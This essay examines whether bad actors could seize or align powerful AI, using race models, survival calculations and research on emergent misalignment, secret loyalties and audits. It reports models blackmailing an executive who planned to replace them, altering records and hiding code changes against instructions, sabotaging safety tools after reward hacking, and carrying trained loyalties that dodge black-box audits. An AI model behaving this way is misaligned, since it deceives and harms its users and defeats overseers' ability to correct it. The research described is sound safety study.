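The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects this to change very soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the contributors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They rely mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one lab. Their earlier forecasts gave considerably later dates, and a forecast that moves this far in one update could move again. Epoch AI's results don't contradict the forecast, since they measure what models could do in late 2026 and the forecast is about 2027.

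If the forecast is right, a project could need almost no one who knows its purpose. At the higher of Grimes's two leak rates, a small lab that went from 400 people who know to ten would cut its chance of a leak within five years from 37% to 1%. Rivals also can't lure AI staff away with a salary, and the leader doesn't have to promise them a share of the prize.

An outside group would gain less from automated researchers than a group at the top of a leading company would, because those researchers still need computers for their experiments. An outside group with a thousand chips and a brilliant AI would be competing against companies with a million chips and an AI at least as good.

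### An AI that says no

If AI replaces the people who might have refused to help, developers can try to build AI that refuses too. Anthropic has made this an explicit aim for its model Claude. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith observe that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed "many hands": soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens who went along. They want Claude to think of itself as one of those hands and to refuse, even if Anthropic asks, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Helping a group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of a few things Claude should never do, whatever the arguments.

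Askell and Carlsmith also say that if Claude has strong evidence that somebody has stolen its weights, or that someone at Anthropic is training it without authority, it should stop helping and become passive. But it shouldn't deceive anyone, sabotage their work, or resist shutdown or retraining. They accept these limits because training is still unreliable, and a model with bad values that fought every attempt to correct it would be dangerous in anybody's hands. But a thief who can retrain the model can then try to train its refusals away, and the model isn't supposed to stop him.

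OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, gives more weight to following instructions. Since October 2026 it has been based on faithfulness to human intent, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. The 2025 version ruled out uses such as persecution, mass surveillance and eroding people's participation in civic life. Limits like these can stop a customer, but they offer less protection against anyone who can rewrite them.

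A model's refusals therefore work best against people who depend on someone else's AI. A company that runs its own model can also watch for misuse and close accounts. Anthropic caught the extortionist this way, but only after he had attacked 17 organisations. Neither safeguard works against people who have an open model's weights because, as Semafor notes, they can remove its guardrails.

A public document also doesn't cover every model a developer has. Askell and Carlsmith wrote theirs for Anthropic's general-access models, and say that some specialised ones don't fully fit it. Developers also keep versions without the usual refusals to test what a model can do. Forethought wants these versions secured even against senior executives. Cotra wants companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training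 them otherwise and an outside body to check. A malicious founder with full control of training could ignore all of this unless someone forced him to comply.

AIs that refuse to help might still slow him down. If he uses AIs as researchers to build the next model, and they have learned not to insert secret loyalties, he first has to retrain them or bring in people who will insert the loyalties by hand. Either way, he needs a few skilled accomplices again, at least for a while.

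### Will the good AIs outnumber the bad?

Kevin Kelly, in The Technium, and Sam Altman both hoped for a different safeguard, in which everyone else's AI would stop a malicious actor's. Altman argued that most people are good and together they contain the few who aren't, so the same should hold for AI if everybody has it. He thought the real danger was a single AI far more powerful than all the others.

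Cotra notes that developers already use AI to find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers can exploit them. Because open-weight models trail the leading models by several months, defenders usually get to use a new ability first. This head start only helps if people use it for defence, and some repairs take much longer than others. A company can update a web service in an afternoon, but a hospital may keep using the same old equipment for a decade.

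Being in the majority also helps less when a single successful attack can cause a disaster. If a thousand careful laboratories have AI and one cult uses it to make a plague, the laboratories can help develop a vaccine, but they can't undo the first infections. Altman's comparison with ordinary crime depends on the fact that criminals can usually do only limited damage before the police arrive.

In a 2015 reply, Scott Alexander agreed that spreading AI widely makes most sense if it improves slowly and people can control it. But he argued that if AI goes from roughly a cow's intelligence to far above a human's within weeks, there will be hardly any time in which everybody has one, and sharing the designs won't create a balance of power. He also doubted that the first such systems would do what anyone wanted. Publishing the designs would then help a hypothetical reckless Dr. Amoral, who could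 download the work of a careful Dr. Good and switch it on before testing is finished, so the least careful person would decide when the system is first used.

He compared open AI to a nuclear bomb that anybody could build from Model T parts, and that would usually blow up half the planet if the builder made a small mistake. That can end badly even if nobody is malicious, and giving the bomb to more good people makes a disaster more likely.

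So far, AI has developed more gradually than in Alexander's fast scenario, and the leading companies have stayed within a few months of one another, as Cotra observes. This supports Altman and Kelly. But the AI Futures Project's forecast implies that this gradual development could end soon, and the majority's advantage depends on nobody pulling far ahead.

Even if AI improves gradually, the argument still assumes that the bad actor is an outsider with an ordinary AI, such as the extortionist with a coding tool or a cult with a downloaded model. But a head of government who had taken control of the leading project would have the best AI in the country and could decide which systems everyone else was allowed to use.

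## Does self-interest give a bad actor a reason to align its AI?

A head of government who has taken over the leading AI project still needs the AI to obey him. If it doesn't, he can't use it against anyone, and he has spent a great deal of money on a system that can outthink his generals and police.

Even a selfish owner has reason to worry about a misaligned superintelligence, because it would threaten him as much as anyone. It would perhaps threaten him sooner, since he is the person most likely to try to switch it off. Selfish people are often careless about the harm they do because others suffer most of it, as when the owner of a factory that poisons a river lives upstream.

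Ambition, like fear, gives a bad actor a reason to align its AI. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, argues that people who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values to the average of everyone's, so the first AIs that match human abilities will probably take orders. The post also suggests that such an AI is easier to build than one with good values of its own, because its owner can correct it along the way, and that this will give the people in charge an excuse to build the kind they already wanted.

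### Which motives call for an obedient AI?

The self-interested power-seeker has the clearest need for an AI aligned with his own goals. If his AI turned out to be kind, cured his diseases, and handed his powers to an elected parliament, he would survive but consider the project a failure.

An ideologue might want an AI that is less obedient to him and serves the doctrine itself, so that it will carry on after his death and no weaker successor can call it off. But he still has to get the AI to adopt the doctrine accurately.

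A sadist who wanted a superintelligence to torment people would have an especially strong reason to align it. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*, a LessWrong post from late 2022, points out that "build us a hell" is about as complicated an instruction as "build us our perfect world", because both depend on a detailed description of what people care about. The post concludes that a developer with poor alignment tools is far more likely to kill everyone than to torment them by accident, so a sadist who understood this would want the best alignment research available.

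A bad actor who wants everyone dead may not need to align his AI, because a superintelligence with an arbitrary goal might kill everyone as a side effect. He therefore has much less reason than other bad actors to spend years making it obey him.

Some people would also welcome AI as humanity's successor. A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* reports talking to people who would accept happier and more efficient AI minds replacing humanity. They need not be malicious and may sincerely think this would make the world better. They wouldn't insist that the AI obey them, since they don't plan to stay in charge. But they would still care what the successors were like, because a universe full of machines that felt nothing would presumably disappoint them.

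### Wanting an aligned AI and waiting for one

Almost everybody on this list wants an aligned AI, then, but an actor can want one badly and still launch an AI that probably isn't aligned. Let v be what success is worth to him, s what his present situation is worth, and p the chance that the AI will obey him. If failure is worth 0, launching is worth pv on average, so he does better by launching when

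p > s / v.

Suppose an executive with money, health and a family values his present life 80% as much as ruling the world (s = 0.8v). He should launch only if the chance of success is above 80%. A ruler who expects a coup next month might value his present situation only 10% as much as success (s = 0.1v). He should launch if the chance of success is anything above 10%, even if failure is almost nine times as likely as success.

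These numbers are only illustrative, and they assume that the actor knows p, cares only about himself, and must either launch now or keep what he has for good. But they show why the survival argument can be right about what selfish people want and still be wrong about how careful they will be. An extreme desire for power has the same effect as desperation, because it raises v. A credible threat to put a dictator on trial would also have this effect, by lowering s, while an offer of safe exile would raise s.

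Most developers have a third option, which is to work on alignment for longer. Suppose that waiting three years would lift the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9, and that in each of those years there is a 20% chance that a rival gets there first. Success is worth 1 and failure 0, so launching now is worth 0.5. The chance that no rival wins in three years is 0.8³, or 0.512. If losing to a rival is also worth 0, waiting is worth

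0.512 × 0.9 = 0.46,

and the actor launches now. But if losing is worth 0.5, he also gets something in the 48.8% of cases where a rival wins:

0.46 + 0.488 × 0.5 = 0.70.

In that case he waits. This is another illustration, which ignores whatever he enjoys or suffers during the three years and assumes that his rivals don't change pace in response to him. Losing is also worth less if the rival's AI might be misaligned. If that AI had a 50% chance of killing everyone, a loss otherwise worth 0.5 would be worth only 0.25, and waiting would be worth 0.58, which is still more than launching.

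Waiting is better whenever losing is worth more than about 0.08. Even an actor who dislikes his rival can be patient, as long as he expects the rival to leave him a tolerable life. A company founder therefore has more reason to wait than a war criminal, because the founder would probably end up rich under almost any winner, while the war criminal might be imprisoned or executed.

The length of the delay matters just as much. If the same improvement took six months instead of three years, the chance of losing the race in the meantime would be about 11%, and waiting would be worth 0.80 even to someone who values losing at zero.

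### Racing against people you hate

In these examples the rivals are a fixed risk, but real rivals also decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams each choose a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). (This s is unrelated to the value of an actor's present situation.) Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

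A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one time in n. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the cost balance:

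se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en),

with a maximum of 1. With μ = 1, the chance of disaster is as follows.

| Teams | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% |

With two teams, halving the enmity eliminates the danger. In the delay example, the actor who values losing at 0 has an enmity of 1, and the actor who values it at 0.5 has an enmity of 0.5. Armstrong and his co-authors leave out enmity above 1, where a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival win. Such a team is spiteful, meaning it values its rival's loss for its own sake, and it could launch an AI it expected to fail.

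The model assumes that every team has the same enmity, but one malicious team could raise everyone's. A careful developer may see losing to another careful developer as a disappointment but losing to a would-be Stalin as no better than extinction. That would give the careful developer a reason to take more risks with safety too. A malicious project could therefore make the world less safe even if it never came close to winning.

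Armstrong and colleagues also found that giving the teams more information raises the risk. In the race with two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own skill level, or if both teams learn both skill levels. When both levels are known, a team can tell that its rival is close, which is when it has the most to gain from cutting corners.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a different conclusion about information because their two firms can change speed at any time in response to what they see. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves, which means holding back so that safety research can catch up. They care only about profits, which a disaster would end for both. They race when the risk is low and pace themselves, out of pure self-interest, when it is high. At risk levels in between, either pattern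 can last.

In the simplest version of this model, the risk of disaster is constant once the firms outrun safety research. Suppose that racing would increase their profits by 20% a year, and that safety research moves half as fast as they could. Pacing would lower their profit growth by 10 percentage points, so both firms are better off pacing if racing carries a yearly risk of disaster above 10%. One firm might still be tempted to break away, especially if it can hide its progress for a while and build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Someone who hides a malicious aim would probably hide their progress too.

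AI companies have started to discuss this openly. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for pacing, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already ahead.

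Two recent papers study a simpler game, whose rules appear in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). Two companies move along a track for at least five rounds, after which each round has a one-in-five chance of being the last. A safe move takes a company forward 1 step and costs money, while an unsafe move takes it forward 1.5 steps. The company ahead at the end wins a prize but may then suffer a setback that wipes out all its earnings. Each unsafe move makes the setback more likely.

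*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates the payoffs when each company always plays safe or always plays unsafe. Two safe companies can expect 59 each. A company that plays unsafe against a safe rival can expect 121.6 multiplied by its chance of escaping the setback. If constant unsafe play carries a setback risk below about 52%, unsafe play is the only stable outcome. Above about 92%, only safe play is stable, and in between both are. In the experiment, falling behind drove players to take risks, so a malicious latecomer might be less careful than the same person in the lead. The loser never suffers the setback in this game, but a misaligned superintelligence would harm the loser too, so holding back would protect him less than it does here.

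States face a similar choice. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let two states either race, with a 15% risk of losing control, or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and in a winner-takes-all race, losing safely is worth 0. Losing control costs C, which can be much larger than 1. For two equally strong states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, their formulas give these results:

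- If C is below about 1.6, both race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, both might race or both might pause, depending on whether they trust each other.
- If C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

A self-interested state can therefore pause if it thinks losing control is much worse than losing the race. An ordinary government might well think so. But a dictator who expects his rival to execute him would die whether he lost the race or lost control, so for him C is close to 0, and he races.

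Roussel and colleagues also consider a case where one state is well ahead and would win 88% of the time if both states raced. For C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the weaker state races. The leader can be careful because it is ahead, but the weaker state has little chance of winning unless it takes risks.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges the idea that racing is in anyone's interest. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people do.) It argues that people may overestimate what the winner would gain, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. This is a good reply to a government that wants to stay secure, but it is less likely to persuade someone who wants to rule the world and has no other way to do it.

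### Safe enough for the owner

A purely selfish actor cares about his own death but not about the deaths of eight billion other people. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* describes a resulting "dangerous valley", a middle range of alignment in which the developer has enough to gain from launching an AI to accept the risk, while everybody else would be better off if he didn't. If the AI is very badly aligned, even a selfish developer will leave it switched off, and if it is very well aligned, launching it is fairly safe for everyone. Research that makes an AI somewhat safer can therefore make a catastrophe more likely, because a developer who would have left the AI switched off may now launch it.

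The executive with a threshold of 0.8 would launch even with a nearly 20% chance of killing everyone. Most people would want far better odds, particularly since he would get most of the benefit.

For a well-meaning developer, the valley ends where the AI is safe enough for everyone, but a bad actor's valley has no such end, because even an AI perfectly aligned with him would subject the rest of us to his rule, which is the bad principal problem. Alignment research makes the AI both more useful to him and less dangerous for him to use. Suppose new techniques raise the chance of controlling a superintelligence from 5% to 15%. The comfortable executive still won't launch, but the cornered ruler, whose threshold is 10%, now will. Everyone else then faces an 85% chance of an AI that nobody controls and a 15% chance of one that he controls.

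*Safeguarding the Safeguards* recommends that governments license risky AI systems, restrict access to very large computing clusters, help companies protect their model weights, and limit the open release of the most powerful models. It predicts that public support for alignment research will do much more good than harm if these measures are in place. It also suggests criminal penalties for misuse, which would probably deter an executive more than a ruler. None of these measures works well against a head of government, because he can grant himself a licence.

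### How much risk would a mortal ruler accept?

A selfish person also has to consider that he will die anyway. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates how much risk people now alive might accept for their own sake. He isn't writing about malicious actors, and he leaves out future generations so that he can study one part of the problem at a time. But a selfish ruler really does ignore future generations, so the calculation fits him fairly well.

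Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the AI kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the size of the prize. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

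This compares launching now with never launching. If safety research reduces the risk over time, the best moment to launch is after

t = (1/r) × ln[f(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

years, or immediately if this is negative. Here f is the chance of failure today, r is the rate at which that chance falls, and m₀ and m₁ are a person's yearly risk of dying before and after a successful launch. Suppose that f is 50% and falls by a fifth each year. Someone with 40 years left should wait a little over seven years, by which time the risk is about 10%. A ruler with ten years left should wait just over two years and launch at a risk of about 31%. Many rulers are old, and the formula gives them a selfish reason to hurry that has nothing to do with rivals.

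Waiting is most worthwhile when safety improves at a moderate speed. If the risk fell by 90% a year, the person with 40 years left would need to wait less than two years. If it fell by only 1% a year, he should launch at once, since he would probably die before the risk fell much.

Bostrom then adds reasons to wait longer. Many people care less about years in the distant future, and few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. People who are comfortable and secure should also prefer a later launch than those who are old, ill or miserable. A healthy dictator with a palace and a loyal army therefore has a lot to lose by launching early.

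Bostrom's preferred strategy is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks and months after such a system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. A developer with a lead could use that time to take precautions. Leads are now only a few months long, but if Bostrom is right about when safety improves fastest, that might be enough to give even a selfish developer a reason to wait.

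In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's paper argues for AI accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving the work toward less scrupulous developers.

### The least worried person moves first

All these calculations use the true chance of success, but people act on the chance they believe in. Suppose the comfortable executive's AI has a 30% chance of obeying him. He wouldn't launch if he knew that, but however selfish and keen to survive he is, he would launch if he wrongly believed the chance was 95%.

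This matters more when more people could launch a superintelligence. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that their AI is safe. The chance that at least one launches is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls this the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everybody. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed concerns about safety.

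Bad actors may misjudge the risk more often than most if they ignore warning signs, as Althaus and Baumann expect, and hire loyal staff who are slow to report problems.

What rulers say in public gives a rough idea of what they believe. Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Donald Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and *The New York Times* reported in September 2026 that he thought a smart president was enough to control AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says his administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. It also says China doesn't obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were racing to build one.

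Governments have acknowledged the danger as well. At a British summit in November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration, warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most advanced AI. By May 2024 eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. Roussel and his co-authors take this as a sign that governments increasingly fear losing control. But the trend can reverse. In January 2025 Trump revoked one of their examples, President Biden's 2023 order that made developers share safety test results with the government.

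None of this makes these governments bad actors. Public statements are also weak evidence of private beliefs. A leader may play down the danger to keep investors happy, or play it up to slow rivals. Some leaders may understand the danger and still prefer the risk to defeat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the enemy was worse than risking nuclear war.

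### Would it help to tell them?

If ignorance makes selfish people reckless, the obvious remedy is to explain the risk to them. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* argues against doing so. (An exfohazard is information that leads to bad outcomes if a large part of society knows it.) The argument goes like this:

1. Any method that can reliably point an AI at everyone's good can also point it at anything else.
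2. Most governments and powerful people, and much of the public, have aims that would be terrible if somebody imposed them on the whole future.
3. People who really understand the danger will also understand the prize, and will start to ask whose wishes the AI should serve.
4. If they then take alignment seriously and succeed, the result could be worse than extinction.

The post therefore recommends telling politicians and the public that advanced AI is dangerous without explaining exactly why. According to the post, this should be enough to get regulations passed and slow development.

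The effect of telling an actor his true odds depends on his situation. Suppose he believes his chance of success is 90% when it is really 30%. The truth will stop the comfortable executive, at least until he can improve the odds. The cornered ruler will launch anyway, but he might spend some time on alignment first. If this raises his chance of success to 60%, everyone else's chance of living under his rule doubles, while the chance of an AI that nobody controls falls from 70% to 40%. People disagree about whether that is an improvement, because they disagree about whether his rule would be worse than extinction.

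One commenter objected that developers might not be able to give an AI whatever goal they choose. AIs trained mainly on human writing may pick up ordinary human values, which a bad actor would find hard to replace. The post's author agreed that this was possible, but noted that even the person who introduced the idea gave it only about a 10% chance.

The post proposes putting a small group of altruistic people who know a lot of philosophy in charge instead, probably from its own community, and admits that this sounds like something a supervillain would say. One commenter objected that "I wouldn't abuse power" is such an old lie that people have evolved to believe it themselves. Another thought the real task was to make sure nobody ever gets total control, but the author doubted that anyone knew how to do that.

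The post also considers whether an engineer might secretly give the AI kinder goals than the ruler ordered, but doubts it, because Russian officials and oligarchs didn't band together to remove Putin in 2022 even though his war was hurting them too. That example is a problem for anyone who relies on a bad actor's helpers to stop him at the last moment.

The advice to keep quiet also has a serious drawback. A government that knows only that AI is somehow dangerous may conclude that it needs better security guards, or that it should build the AI before its enemies do. In Roussel's model, a pause lasts only between states that think losing control would be much worse than losing the race, and a vague warning may not convince them of that. It is probably too late for secrecy anyway. Since the post appeared, heads of government have discussed the danger at summits and heads of AI companies have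 discussed it in public, so anyone rich enough to build a superintelligence has had many chances to learn that it might obey only its owner.

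## Could a bad actor succeed in aligning an AI to harmful ends?

An owner who knows his AI might not obey him can probably use the same methods as other developers to try to make it obey. Developers show a model examples of the behaviour they want, reward the answers they like, and test the result. These steps work on whatever behaviour the developer picks, so rewarding a model for finding dissidents will make it better at finding them.

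The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts this consequence in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). He thinks an aligned AI should follow a detailed written specification and fill any gaps in ways that ordinary people, such as a jury, would find reasonable. He prefers this to an AI that reasons from its own idea of the good and might decide that a benevolent AI dictatorship is best for humanity. The drawback is that his AI would never overrule its chain of command on moral grounds, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he treated a missile warning as a false alarm. Barak also grants that somebody could write a specification that says "do maximum harm", though he doesn't think this would necessarily lead to doom.

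A bad actor would presumably leave out the jury. But no specification covers everything, so a model has to learn what an order means from somewhere. If it learns this from human writing, it might show some ordinary decency in cases the specification doesn't cover.

### Is obedience the easier target?

Someone who wants an AI with good values has to choose the values and describe them well enough to cover situations nobody has thought of, all before the AI is too powerful to change. One commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* objects to this approach because a mistake in the values might be permanent. The owner of an obedient AI can manage with a much vaguer idea of what he wants, because he can give an order, ask the AI what it plans to do, and change the order if he doesn't like the answer.

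Both good and bad owners have this advantage, but the post's author worries in the comments that it may help bad owners more, since a decent person would hesitate to tell an AI to hide and build a robot army.

But the argument shows only that making an AI obedient is easier than making it good, and making it obedient could still be very hard. The owner has to notice when something has gone wrong, and the AI has to keep accepting correction after it becomes much smarter than the owner. Nobody has tested the second condition, because nobody has an AI that smart.

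### Bad lessons spread

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that teaching a model to do harm is less clean than teaching it to help, which suggests that alignment methods aren't completely neutral about purpose. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security holes and didn't mention them. Then they asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world.

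The model sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice, or admired Nazis. On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. On a broader set of questions they had fixed in advance, about 6% were misaligned. Other models, including the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, showed the same effect, mostly more weakly.

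In the control experiments, a model trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers. So did a model trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had requested it for a computer security class. The misalignment therefore came from what the code implied about the writer's intentions. A "jailbroken" model, trained to comply with harmful requests, accepted many more of them than the other models did, but it seldom gave sinister answers to ordinary questions.

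*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, showed that the effect isn't limited to security holes by reproducing it with wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. All eight caused more misalignment than the insecure code did, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more than obviously wrong advice. The researchers traced much of the effect to patterns inside the model that correspond to kinds of character, above all a toxic one. A model trained on a great deal of human writing has learned patterns for the kind of person who gives bad advice on purpose, and the simplest way to fit the new examples may be for it to act like that kind of person in general.

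Training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly elsewhere too, which should worry someone who wants an AI that is cruel to his enemies and dependable otherwise. This is hard to fix just by adjusting the pace of training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules on one set of harmful examples and found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow lesson equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

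Other remedies work better. The OpenAI researchers largely restored a model's good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models that learned to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement to take up extreme sports from training that also included ordinary conversations. Only one became noticeably misaligned in general, giving misaligned answers about 18% of the time. A bad actor can read these papers too, so emergent misalignment seems more likely to cause problems for careless developers than to stop every malicious one.

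### Would the AI turn on its owner?

The experiments on emergent misalignment don't measure whether an AI that learned to harm strangers would also harm whoever taught it. In most of them, researchers asked the model questions and graded its answers, and the setup included no owner for the model to harm.

GPT-4o was also trained to give insecure code to people who had asked only for code, so it was learning to cheat the person it worked for. A bad actor wants nearly the reverse, an AI that serves him honestly while it harms other people. The nearest controls are the jailbroken model and the one that wrote insecure code on request, and both stayed fairly normal. Neither is a close match, since the jailbroken model would help anyone and the other had a legitimate reason to write insecure code. Still, they give some reason to think that training an AI to serve a bad actor faithfully might not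 make it turn against him.

A model that learns to cheat its developer is more likely to misbehave in other ways. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on a November 2025 paper in which Anthropic trained a model on real coding environments from Claude's development. The model learned to get high scores without doing the work. It then began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained it to. When the researchers asked it to help with software for detecting such cheating, it tried to weaken the software about 12% of the time. Most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared when they told the model during training that cheating was allowed, which fits Betley and colleagues' finding about the security class.

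A boss who rewards his staff for results without asking how they got them would probably teach his AI, too, that methods don't matter. Someone without malicious aims could make this mistake, but someone who wants results at any cost seems unusually likely to make it.

Models have also acted against the people they worked for without any such training. In experiments Anthropic published in 2025, models working for a fictional company often blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing that behaviour, but its 2026 case studies include agents that altered records or hid a code change against a user's instructions. In some of these cases, the model was protecting another model.

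In a further experiment, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's own work and behave normally for everyone else. A bad actor would want the reverse, an AI that harms outsiders and serves its owner. The models mostly behaved as trained, but they also sabotaged some coding tasks that had nothing to do with Anthropic. An AI trained to harm outsiders might likewise sometimes harm its owner. The spillover was small, with two of the three models blatantly sabotaging outside users' coding tasks less than 1% of the time. Even that rate would be too high for a dictator who has put the AI in charge of his bodyguards, though a software company might tolerate it for a while.

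### How well do hidden loyalties hold?

Secret loyalties could help a small group take power, and training a model to have one is the most direct test of whether a developer can give an AI a lasting harmful purpose. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of an open-weight model to encourage users toward extreme acts, such as political violence, when those acts would benefit one particular politician. The model was supposed to behave like any other assistant the rest of the time.

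The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations where it was meant to, at all three model sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations where it wasn't meant to, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. In ordinary chat the models were almost indistinguishable from the originals. These results are the best evidence against relying on emergent misalignment to thwart a bad actor, because they show that a harmful aim doesn't have to spread through the whole model.

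The politician might not be able to rely on this loyalty. It surfaced in only 40% to 70% of cases when an AI auditor that had been told about the loyalty led the conversation, and almost never in a second set of models. The true rates may be even lower, because one of the untrained models also gave answers that looked loyal. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with more resources could make the loyalty more reliable.

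Auditors who could talk to the models but not look inside them found nothing unless somebody told them whom the model served. With the name, the best method drew out the loyalty in at most 17% of answers. This is less hopeless than it sounds, because the untrained models never produced a false alarm in these tests. If one answer in ten gives the secret away, and the answers are independent, an auditor who asks 30 times has a

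1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96%

chance of seeing it at least once. The hard part is guessing the name. Checking the training data worked better, and an AI monitor that read 100 random examples found harmful ones in every mixture the researchers tried. But outsiders rarely get to see a developer's training data.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original model did. An AI auditor, allowed ten guesses about each model, found the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58% with the most useful extra tool.

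Repeating an audit helps less than these averages suggest. The auditor recognised a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but in one model it noticed a bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 attempts. In a similar game, three out of four human teams found a model's hidden objective.

The training had side effects too. Three of the models that Sheshadri and colleagues checked closely kept about 95% of their ability to follow instructions, but they sometimes invented facts or wandered off topic. Those faults are tolerable in a chatbot but would matter more in a system that gives its owner military advice.

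Weak audits make it hard for outsiders to know what a malicious developer has built, and the developer also has this problem with his own staff. A ruler can't easily check whether his chief engineer has made the AI loyal to the engineer instead. But unlike an outside auditor, he can inspect the training data and probably has a short list of suspects.

All these loyalties were narrow. A ruler needs an AI that looks for chances to advance his interests and uses its own judgment about how to take them. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats it as an open question whether anyone can build that with current methods. It also describes apparent loyalty in xAI's Grok 4, which in July 2025 turned out to be consulting Elon Musk's stated views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and had emerged from the model's knowledge of who had made it.

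### The best-funded developers still fail

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one measuring whether it stayed within its permissions and the other whether it reported its actions truthfully.

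These are failures of obedience, so a dictator would object to them as much as any customer would. OpenAI had more money and more alignment researchers than almost any malicious project could get, yet its newer model did worse than the older one in both respects.

Earlier in the year, OpenAI had paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand its monitoring and strengthen its alignment training. The leading developers are months ahead of most others, so a two-week delay matters little to them. But someone who expects a coup or a rival's breakthrough might be unwilling to pause.

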